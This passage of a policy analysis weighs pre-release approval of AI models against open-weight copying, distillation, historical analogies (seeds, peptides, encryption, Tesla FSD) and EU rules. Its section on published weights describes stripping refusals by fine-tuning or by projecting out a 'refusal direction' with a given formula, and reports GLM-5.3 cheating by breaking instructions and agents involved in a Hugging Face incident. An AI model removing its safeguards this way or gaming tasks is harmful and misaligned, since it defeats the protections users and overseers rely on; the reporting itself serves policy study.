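The European Commission is trying to find out how far existing law covers harm before release. Its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents after it judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The questions concern security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

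Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This seems to cover OpenAI's research model, which the company never planned to sell. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the incident involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act uses "real-world conditions" for planned trials outside a laboratory, so the phrase fits an accidental escape poorly.

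The Commission may have a better case over models that were already on sale. OpenAI says agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face incident, and it had released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. The Commission could argue that a developer's duty to assess and reduce serious risks also covers what these models do in the developer's own tests.

On December 6, 2026, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could then fine the companies up to 3 percent of their yearly sales. Developers will not need the Commission's permission to train a model or use one internally, even if the Commission wins. If the Commission loses, a developer could avoid the Act's duties for a dangerous model by keeping it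 in-house and using it to build the next one.

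## Copying and catching up outside the gate

Even a regulator that could inspect every leading developer would control only what those developers release. If someone else can copy a product or build an equivalent, people may get that version without waiting for approval. This has happened with seeds, drugs and encryption software, although the approval process still caused some delay in each case.

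### Illegal soy and cotton

Soy plants pollinate themselves, so a farmer who saves beans from one harvest can grow the same modified variety the next year. Argentina allowed Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soy in 1996. Brazil's biosafety commission cleared it in 1998, but a consumer group and Greenpeace sued, and the courts blocked commercial planting until the government had studied the environmental effects. Farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, a southern state on the Argentine border, smuggled in seed instead.

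By 2003 farmers were growing the illegal soy on most of the state's soy land. An industry-backed estimate put Brazil's total that year at 3 million hectares, about a seventh of the country's soy. The government could not realistically destroy that much of a major export crop. In March 2003 it let farmers sell the illegal harvest, in September it let them plant saved seed, and in March 2005 a new law made the crop permanently legal.

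The court ruling did delay farmers further north. Soy flowers according to day length, so Argentine varieties grew poorly in the tropical states, and seed companies could not yet sell modified varieties suited to those states. The area planted with modified soy roughly tripled between 2003 and 2005, which suggests that many farmers had been waiting for legal seed.

In India, the seed company Mahyco imported Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton in 1996 and was still testing it in 2001, when regulators asked for another year of trials. That October, officials confirmed that farmers in Gujarat were already growing unapproved insect-resistant cotton from a small company, Navbharat Seeds. Bollworms had ruined ordinary cotton that season, so the healthy fields stood out. Estimates of the area planted with the unapproved cotton range from about 4,000 to more than 10,000 hectares. Regulators ordered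 the crop burned, but the order was mostly not enforced.

India approved three of Mahyco's varieties in March 2002. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against modified crops, calls this "approval-by-contamination", but the extra year of trials was ending, so approval might have come then anyway. Navbharat's variety stayed illegal. Seed producers kept crossing and selling it, and by 2004 unapproved seed probably covered more land than approved seed. The same has since happened with herbicide-tolerant cotton, with an unapproved variety holding nearly a fifth of India's market for modified cotton seed by 2022, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving insect resistant Bt GMO corn* (2022).

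*Stealth Seeds* (Herring, 2007) describes farmers in both countries saving, crossing, repackaging and exchanging seed beyond the control of governments or the companies that owned the traits.

### Weight-loss drugs sold before approval

Retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug from Eli Lilly, was still in trials in 2026, but Americans could already buy it online. The drug is a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. Its structure is public, and laboratories can assemble it with standard machines that add one amino acid at a time. *'I wouldn't dare take these drugs'* (Olcott, 2026) describes salespeople in Chinese office blocks offering injectable peptides to customers overseas.

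Eleven shipments of retatrutide arrived in the United States from China in the first quarter of 2026, and officials let in at least eight of them, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fishy Peptide Freight* (2026). Some were declared as several kilograms. At 12 milligrams a week, the highest dose in Lilly's main trials, one kilogram can treat about 1,600 people for a year, so customs officers have to find very small parcels. The same group's *Tens of thousands of units of retatrutide* (2026) reports that suppliers of weight-loss drugs also change product descriptions and customs codes to avoid scrutiny.

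Limited enforcement, as well as cheap synthesis, weakened drug control. The FDA has the power to stop these sales, but Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, counts only 14 warning letters to retatrutide sellers since 2024 and calls the enforcement ineffective. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2026) to one seller notes that the seller's website also called the drug "GLP-1-R peptide". Seizing more shipments and prosecuting more sellers might have kept the market smaller.

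Buyers also get a worse product. Public Citizen reports that many samples were impure and that others were stronger or weaker than labeled. The Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Study finds black market retatrutide is not as effective* (2026) describes a study in which 378 users lost less weight than people in the clinical trials. Poor quality may explain the difference, but trial patients also have doctors supervising their doses. People who want a dependable drug that their insurer might cover still have to wait for approval.

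### Encryption as a munition

Software is much easier to smuggle than peptides. In the early 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a State Department license to export it. From 1992, officials quickly approved exports of mass-market products that used keys of no more than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995, a French researcher found one by brute force in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values.

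In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and gave it to friends, one of whom posted it online. People abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. US export controls on encryption software didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code of a new version on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

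Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued in 1995 over the license requirement. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to almost any country after a single technical review, and anyone could post public source code after notifying the government. The case therefore left no binding precedent, and it is even less clear whether model weights count as speech, since people cannot read them.

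The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products. From the mid-1990s until the rules changed, Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad, so foreign users who relied on the browser's built-in encryption waited about five years for the strong version. Many Americans also used the weak version, because they had to confirm where they lived before downloading the strong one. A National Research Council committee concluded in 1996 that the controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption within the United States, because companies preferred to sell one version everywhere.

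Determined users abroad hardly had to wait for strong encryption. A free Australian program released in 1997 restored full-strength encryption to exported copies of Netscape, and a 1999 survey counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States. Regulation explains only part of the slow adoption. In a 1999 experiment, only four of 12 people managed to sign and encrypt an email with PGP in 90 minutes. Most web pages Firefox users opened were unencrypted until about 2017, long after the export controls had gone.

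### Why nobody can recall published weights

An open-weight model is easier to copy than a seed and, unlike encryption software in 1991, it may have users around the world within hours. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the controls it would have over a hosted model. A regulator that approves a release by mistake can order the developer to delete its files, but the order won't remove the copies on other people's computers.

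The safeguards that are copied along with a model's weights are also weak. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples at a cost of less than 20 cents.

People can also remove refusals without any training. While a model processes a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the average lists for harmful and harmless requests in 2024 and found that the difference between them gave a single direction on which refusal depended. If *h* is one of the model's lists and *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

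*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

removes the part of *h* that leads to a refusal and leaves the rest alone. Applying this throughout a model stopped most refusals in 13 open-weight models, with little effect on their other abilities. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that open-weight models remain vulnerable to this technique, so its own tests of refusal set only a lower bound on misuse.

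Z.AI held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to complete safety checks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's warning about GLM-5.2 is consistent with their findings.

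Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether new methods will make models harder to modify. If such methods worked reliably, a regulator could approve open weights on the condition that developers used them. Until then, it would have to judge the model as if its safeguards had been removed.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A company can copy some of a hosted model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Researchers at Stanford did this in 2023 with 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. Their model, Alpaca, followed everyday instructions well, but later research found that models trained this way learned the stronger model's style better than its knowledge.

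Distillation works better when the answers include detailed reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 percent on a mathematics competition, ahead of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. The smaller model must already be capable before this training, and distillation doesn't replace all the other work of building a frontier model.

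Developers that host their models can hide the models' full reasoning and close accounts that seem to be collecting answers to copy them. If a regulator keeps a model from the public, copiers can't collect its answers at all.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent measurement of the lag. For each open-weight model, it counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the best one was then 93 days behind. Earlier open-weight flagships were mostly two to six months behind at release.

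Epoch AI (2026) found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. The lag rises to six months if the open model must have a higher score outright.

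Public tests probably overstate the ability of open models, because developers can train on similar questions. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 81 on a public test of software engineering, but at 41.7 and 78 on a test it had kept private. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. It also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which could exaggerate the lag on private tests.

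AISI measured the lag in hacking ability separately and in July put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar figure for GLM-5.3.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by December 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
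| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All these figures cover only closed models that open models have already matched. Nobody can yet measure how long open models will take to match Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's index in December. Closed developers may also have had stronger models in private, which would make the true gap longer.

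### Eighteen days, thirty days and two years

Suppose a regulator holds a finished model for *D* days, and an equivalent that needs no approval appears *L* days after the model was ready. Users who can switch to the equivalent wait for whichever comes first, so their delay is

min(*D*, *L*).

The table uses three values of *L*: the 64 days that Kimi K3.1 Pro took, about four months, and about nine months, which is the middle of the range for private tests.

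| Hold (*D*) | Delay if *L* is 64 days | Delay if *L* is 120 days | Delay if *L* is 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 18 days | 18 days | 18 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Two years | 64 days | 120 days | 270 days |

Open-weight models don't reduce the delay from the shorter holds, because the regulator releases the held model before they catch up. They do remove most of the delay from a two-year hold. With the middle value of *L*, if the regulator held every new model for two years, users who could switch to open-weight models would always be about four months behind the frontier instead of 24.

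The calculation depends on which ability users want. The 18-day export controls on Fable 5 kept its full range of abilities from the public, but several other models could already reproduce the disputed findings, so *L* was zero for users who wanted only that ability.

Some users can't switch. If a share *s* of them can, the average delay is

*s* · min(*D*, *L*) + (1 − *s*)*D*.

If half of users can switch, the hold lasts two years and *L* is 120 days, the average delay is 425 days. The share of users who can switch is probably growing, at least among programmers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that drove Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

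A government could try to lengthen *L* by requiring approval for open-weight models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review leaves them out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated banning open models last summer and decided against it. An American rule would bind developers such as Amazon, whose Ergo was the best American open-weight model in early December. Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored higher. Holding Ergo back would therefore have done little to delay anyone willing to use a Chinese model.

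### When followers learn from the leader

So far *L* has been fixed, as if followers would progress at the same speed whether or not the leader released its model. In practice they can distill a released model, use it to write their own software, and study what it does well. Suppose that during a hold they work at only a fraction *v* of their usual speed. They need *L* days of work at full speed to catch up, which takes *L*/*v* days while the hold lasts. The delay for users who can switch becomes

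min(*D*, *L*/*v*).

If *L* is 120 days and *v* is one half, a two-year hold delays these users by 240 days instead of 120. If *v* is one quarter, it delays them by 480 days. A 30-day hold still delays them by 30 days. But followers working at half speed lose 15 days of progress during that hold, so the open equivalent arrives on day 135 instead of day 120.

No one has measured *v*, but the history of Mythos offers some evidence. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, so few outsiders could train on its answers. In August, Z.AI released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues say can also build complete cyberattacks on its own. On a test of building working exploits, Z.AI reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview, although the two used different setups. Restricting the model evidently didn't stop followers from making fast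 progress. However, Z.AI could have learned from GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, which the public could use for part of that time. If every American developer had held back its models, *v* might have been lower.

The delay was still useful. Anthropic says organizations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model.

A long hold could also speed followers up. Customers who can't buy the best American model may pay Moonshot or Z.AI instead, and those companies can spend the money on chips and staff. If that made followers a quarter faster, *v* would be 1.25 and the 120 days would shrink to 96. Such a speedup seems unlikely during a month-long review, since few customers would switch suppliers to avoid so short a wait.

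### What still limits copies

Anyone can download a large model, but few people can run one at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026), which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip holds 0.141 terabytes, so the model needs at least 20 of them. Renting three eight-chip servers would cost $72 an hour at $3 per chip. A company can easily afford that, but most individuals would have to use a hosting service, which a government can identify and regulate. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card caught up with the frontier within a year.

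Serving a model to a whole country takes more computing power than running one copy. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If the United States barred its data centers from running an unapproved model, foreign hosts would struggle to serve hundreds of millions of Americans.

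Running costs are a weak barrier for anyone with access to the hardware. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper models didn't get as far.

Reliability matters more. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attacks on a simulated company network, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven out of ten. At a 10 percent success rate, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At 65 percent, three are enough. Ten trials can't establish the rate precisely. An attacker who can easily retry may not mind the failures, but on a real network each one might alert the defenders. Businesses have a similar problem if their staff must find a model's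 mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in separate tests, GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by breaking its instructions.

Legal risk mainly deters companies. Lambert (2026) notes in *Open Language Models* that Kimi K3's license requires hosting services to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and that courts have tested few such terms. An approval law could add penalties for hosting or using an unapproved model. A bank would probably obey and wait the full two years for the approved model, while a criminal group with rented servers would ignore the law and wait only until someone published an equivalent.

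## Approving the model or approving each use

Once a model is approved, a bank might use it to write emails, look for fraud or decide who gets a mortgage. These uses carry very different risks, and the model's developer may not have tested any of them. The FDA can weigh a drug's benefits and harms for the condition named in the application, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. A regulator can either approve the model without knowing all its uses or approve only the products built for particular uses.

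### Prescriptions outside the label

Drug regulators have the same problem on a smaller scale. American doctors can legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition the FDA never considered, a practice known as off-label use. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) estimated that 21 percent of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that about 73 percent of that use had little or no scientific support.

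In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed 46,021 patients in Quebec. About 12 percent of the patients' new prescriptions were off-label. Harmful side effects were 44 percent more common with off-label prescriptions, after allowing for differences between patients. Off-label uses supported by strong evidence were about as safe as approved ones.

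Approval therefore controls when a drug goes on sale better than it controls how people use it later. Doctors limit the risk of off-label (unapproved) uses because they know the patient's history and can stop the drug if it causes harm. Insurers often refuse to pay for off-label uses without good evidence, and drug companies can't advertise them. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle accusations that included promoting drugs for unapproved uses.

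The developer of a hosted model could enforce something like a drug label by blocking certain requests, as Anthropic's classifiers do with hacking requests. But most people who use a chatbot decide for themselves what to use it for, with no doctor or insurer involved.

### What each kind of approval can slow

Model approval delays a new model for every user, while sector approval delays only products for regulated uses. The sector delay is often much longer, because the regulator can ask for evidence about the specific use. If products for regulated uses make up a share *s* of all AI use and wait *D* years, the average delay across all use is *sD*. If *s* is one fifth and *D* is five years, the average delay is one year, compared with 30 days under a month-long review of the model, although four fifths of use isn't delayed at all.

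| | Model approval | Sector approval |
|---|---|---|
| **First release of a new model** | Delays it for everyone | No effect |
| **Use in regulated fields** | Adds a short wait before firms can build on the model | Can add years |
| **Use in other fields** | Short delay | No effect |
| **Growth of capability** | Small effect, unless the hold is long or covers internal use | Very small effect |
| **Dangerous abilities such as hacking** | Can keep them out of a public release | Little effect, since criminals don't apply |

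Sector approval has little effect on capability because AI developers earn much of their money in sectors that don't require it. Programming brings in a large part of Anthropic's revenue, and most software needs no approval. A developer that couldn't sell anything to hospitals could still pay for its next training run.

The R Street Institute prefers regulation by use. It argues that dozens of agencies already have the expertise to judge AI in areas such as transport or policing, and that a single agency responsible for every use would regulate the whole economy. This is a good argument for uses that belong to one industry. It doesn't help much with hacking, which led the US government to act against Fable 5, because a hacker can use the same model to attack a hospital or a bank.

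### Tesla under American and European rules

Driver-assistance software is a good test of sector approval because Tesla has offered versions of one system under two sets of rules. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. The Dutch authority, RDW, explains that in the European Union a national authority must approve a vehicle type in advance.

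American drivers have had FSD since the end of 2020, according to heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. Tesla began with a small group and, in November 2022, opened the software to every North American customer who had paid for it. The following February, Tesla (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 American vehicles that had the software or were about to get it. The software could make them exceed speed limits and drive through intersections illegally. Tesla fixed it with an update over the internet, so owners kept their cars.

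In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Tesla was supposed to deliver its data by January 19, 2026, but got two extensions, the second to March 9, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic* (2026).

Self-certification also covers much bigger changes. Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and began commercial service with it in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026. NHTSA started examining the basis for that certification the same day (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

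In Europe, Tesla and RDW tested FSD together for about 18 months. Tesla drove more than 1.6 million kilometers on EU roads, took customers on more than 13,000 rides and ran more than 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek (2026). RDW did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. RDW approved the system on April 10, 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. Sensors check that drivers are watching the road and have their hands free to take the wheel. RDW requires monthly safety reports instead of the usual annual ones.

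Tesla needed an exemption for FSD because the existing rules are written for separate functions, such as lane keeping and speed control, whereas FSD is a single neural network that learned to imitate human driving. According to Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, an applicant for an exemption must show that the new technology is at least as safe as the rules require. Even a regulator that covers only one use can therefore have trouble with a system that doesn't divide neatly into functions.

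Other EU countries can recognize the Dutch approval or wait for a vote. Twelve had recognized it by early December, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. Loupia (2026) reports in *L’Italie autorise le FSD de Tesla avant le vote européen* that Italy was the first large country to do so and that France still refuses. Approval across the EU needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65 percent of the population. Two meetings ended without a vote, and officials moved the next one from December 1 to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). If the proposal fails, the national approvals will expire after six months.

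### How much of the wait was due to approval

Dutch drivers got FSD more than five years after the first Americans, but approval explains only part of that gap. The 2020 version was an unfinished test product, and Tesla rebuilt the software around a single neural network in 2024. Joint testing with RDW started that autumn. RDW also warns that the American and European versions are not comparable.

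Australia can serve as a rough control, as Britain did for American drug regulation. Australia didn't require advance approval for this kind of supervised system, yet Tesla launched FSD there only in September 2025, about seven months before the Dutch approval. On that comparison, the approval requirement delayed FSD by about seven months for Dutch drivers and, as of early December, by almost 15 months for French drivers. The true delay could be longer, because Europe is a much bigger market and Tesla might have adapted the software for Europe first if it could have sold it there freely. Tesla had less reason to prepare a European version before September 2024, when the United Nations rule for such systems, which the EU applies, took effect.

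Tesla has spent some of the delay since April changing the product. Traficom worried that drivers could set the system to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50 percent, and that they might struggle to take back a steering wheel that was already turning. In the autumn Tesla cut the maximum to 10 percent, required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 kilometers per hour, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The European Commission wants further technical changes before the vote. Americans got the software sooner partly because no one had to approve it first.

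Approval would have taken much longer if RDW had demanded statistical proof that FSD rarely kills anyone. Its assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometers (about 1.1 million miles) of driving in Europe. The standard Tutt suggested for self-driving cars would require about 265 million miles without a fatal accident. RDW could accept less data because a human driver supervises FSD, and RDW could compare Teslas that had FSD with Teslas that didn't.

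Data from ordinary use would not have settled the question either. Senator Markey's office (2026) told NHTSA that Tesla's safety statistics compare different kinds of crashes and exaggerate FSD's advantage. Tesla acknowledges in *Article 39*, a page on the European application, that its comparisons can't show cause and effect as a randomized experiment would.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is trying a form of sector approval that lets a product start quickly under close supervision. On October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments there without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect. From there to the 500th patient, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and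 then they check a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

Each stage lasts for a set number of patients rather than a fixed period. With 20 new patients a day, Nolla would finish the first stage in five days and the second in 25. By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 3 percent. After 500, the limit would be 0.6 percent. That may be enough for acne creams, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill a patient. Federal law on medical devices also still applies, because the state can waive only its own rules on who may prescribe.

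### Medical answers without a medical device

General chatbots reach far more patients without any device review. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT health questions every week. That month the company introduced ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's medical records, and described the product as unsuitable for diagnosis or treatment.

American law defines a medical device by its intended use. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA infers this from the maker's claims and the product's design. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the reasons for its advice. The FDA loosened its guidance on such software in January 2026. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, but a chatbot that gives general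 information can stay outside device regulation. A general chatbot could therefore discuss a rash without review, but a company selling the same model as a tool for diagnosing rashes would probably need FDA authorization.

Sector approval has helped keep generative AI out of products with a declared medical purpose, but patients ask general chatbots medical questions anyway. This resembles off-label use, except that no doctor has to agree. A chatbot can't do everything an authorized product could, such as order a scan or bill an insurer.

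### Why careful industries adopt AI slowly

Medicine might have been slow to adopt AI even without the FDA. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption. They argue that adoption takes decades in work where errors are dangerous, because models can fail in unexpected ways, organizations have to redesign jobs around them, and regulators demand evidence. For example, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

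They also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only about 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours.

OpenAI later reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT a year earlier. Such fast growth is hard to reconcile with slow adoption in general, though Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest claim is about dangerous work. Programming, where people adopted AI quickly, offers some support for their wider argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Other steps, such as reviewing and testing the code, probably limited the increase in releases.

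Evidence from driving is mixed on how much regulation slows adoption. Tesla's FSD spread to hundreds of thousands of American cars in just over two years, without prior approval, because drivers took responsibility for its mistakes. Fully driverless cars took much longer. Google began its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020. Waymo started in Arizona, which required little in advance, so most of that wait was technical. Approval can delay adoption only if it comes after the technology and its customers are ready.

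### When slow adoption is worth its cost

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built an economic model to work out how fast a society should adopt a technology that may prove disastrous. In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to go back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

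People learn about the danger only by waiting. Let *μ* be the believed chance that a disaster is coming. If it is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ* per year. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident, so

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, *μ* starts at 20 percent and the average wait for a disaster is 20 years, so *λ* is 0.05. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* has fallen to about 8 percent.

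A sector should adopt the new technology when

*G* > *μληB*,

where *G* is the extra output it would gain this year, *η* is the chance that it couldn't switch back after a disaster, and *B* is what being stuck would cost it. Sectors with small potential damages pass this test first, and others follow as *μ* falls and the technology improves. Gradual adoption lets society collect some of the benefits while it learns whether the rest are safe.

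In the example, half the sectors can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it improves 1.8 points faster, because a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it.

These periods are sensitive to how good the new technology is at the start. The example assumes that it is initially no better than the old one, so waiting forgoes almost no benefit at first. With the slower improvement rate, no sector should adopt it for about 18 years. If it started 20 percent better, the first sectors should adopt it after about three years, and full adoption would come about eight years sooner. Making adoption easier to reverse, as Gans (2024) recommends, also shortens the wait. Halving *η* would cut the initial 18 years to about 12.

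The model also supports restricting AI by sector. Companies adopt AI too early when other people bear some of the damage. A single tax on every use can slow adoption, but it can't change which sectors adopt first. A social media company might adopt AI that spreads disinformation early because it profits while others are harmed. Barring AI from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen can correct the order. Under their assumptions, Acemoglu and Lensman show that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation.

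Those assumptions make regulation look easier than it is. In the model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people how to use it safely, as Utah's pilot could, or might increase the risk. The model also assumes that a sector the regulator closes stays closed, with no unlicensed copies, foreign suppliers or patients who turn to a general chatbot. If half the use continued anyway, the rule might prevent only about half the damage, while law-abiding firms would lose all the benefits. The technology also improves at a fixed rate, so the model can't show whether slower adoption would reduce developers' revenue and slow the technology itself.

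### Europe's rules for high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is the largest attempt to regulate AI by its uses. Its high-risk list includes hiring, university admissions, credit scoring, some police work and the operation of critical infrastructure. It also covers AI safety components in products such as medical devices and elevators. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and show that the systems are accurate and secure. Most providers assess their own systems, but AI in a medical device usually needs an outside body's approval as well.

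The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Companies can meanwhile sell hiring software in Europe without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

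The later dates may even speed up some releases. The Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless the provider significantly changes their design afterward. A company with a nearly finished hiring tool therefore has a reason to release it before December 2027 and then change its design as little as possible.

The Act deals with general-purpose models by making whoever chooses a high-risk use responsible for it. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. Officials would have much more trouble finding a manager who pastes applications into a chatbot than finding a company that advertises hiring software.
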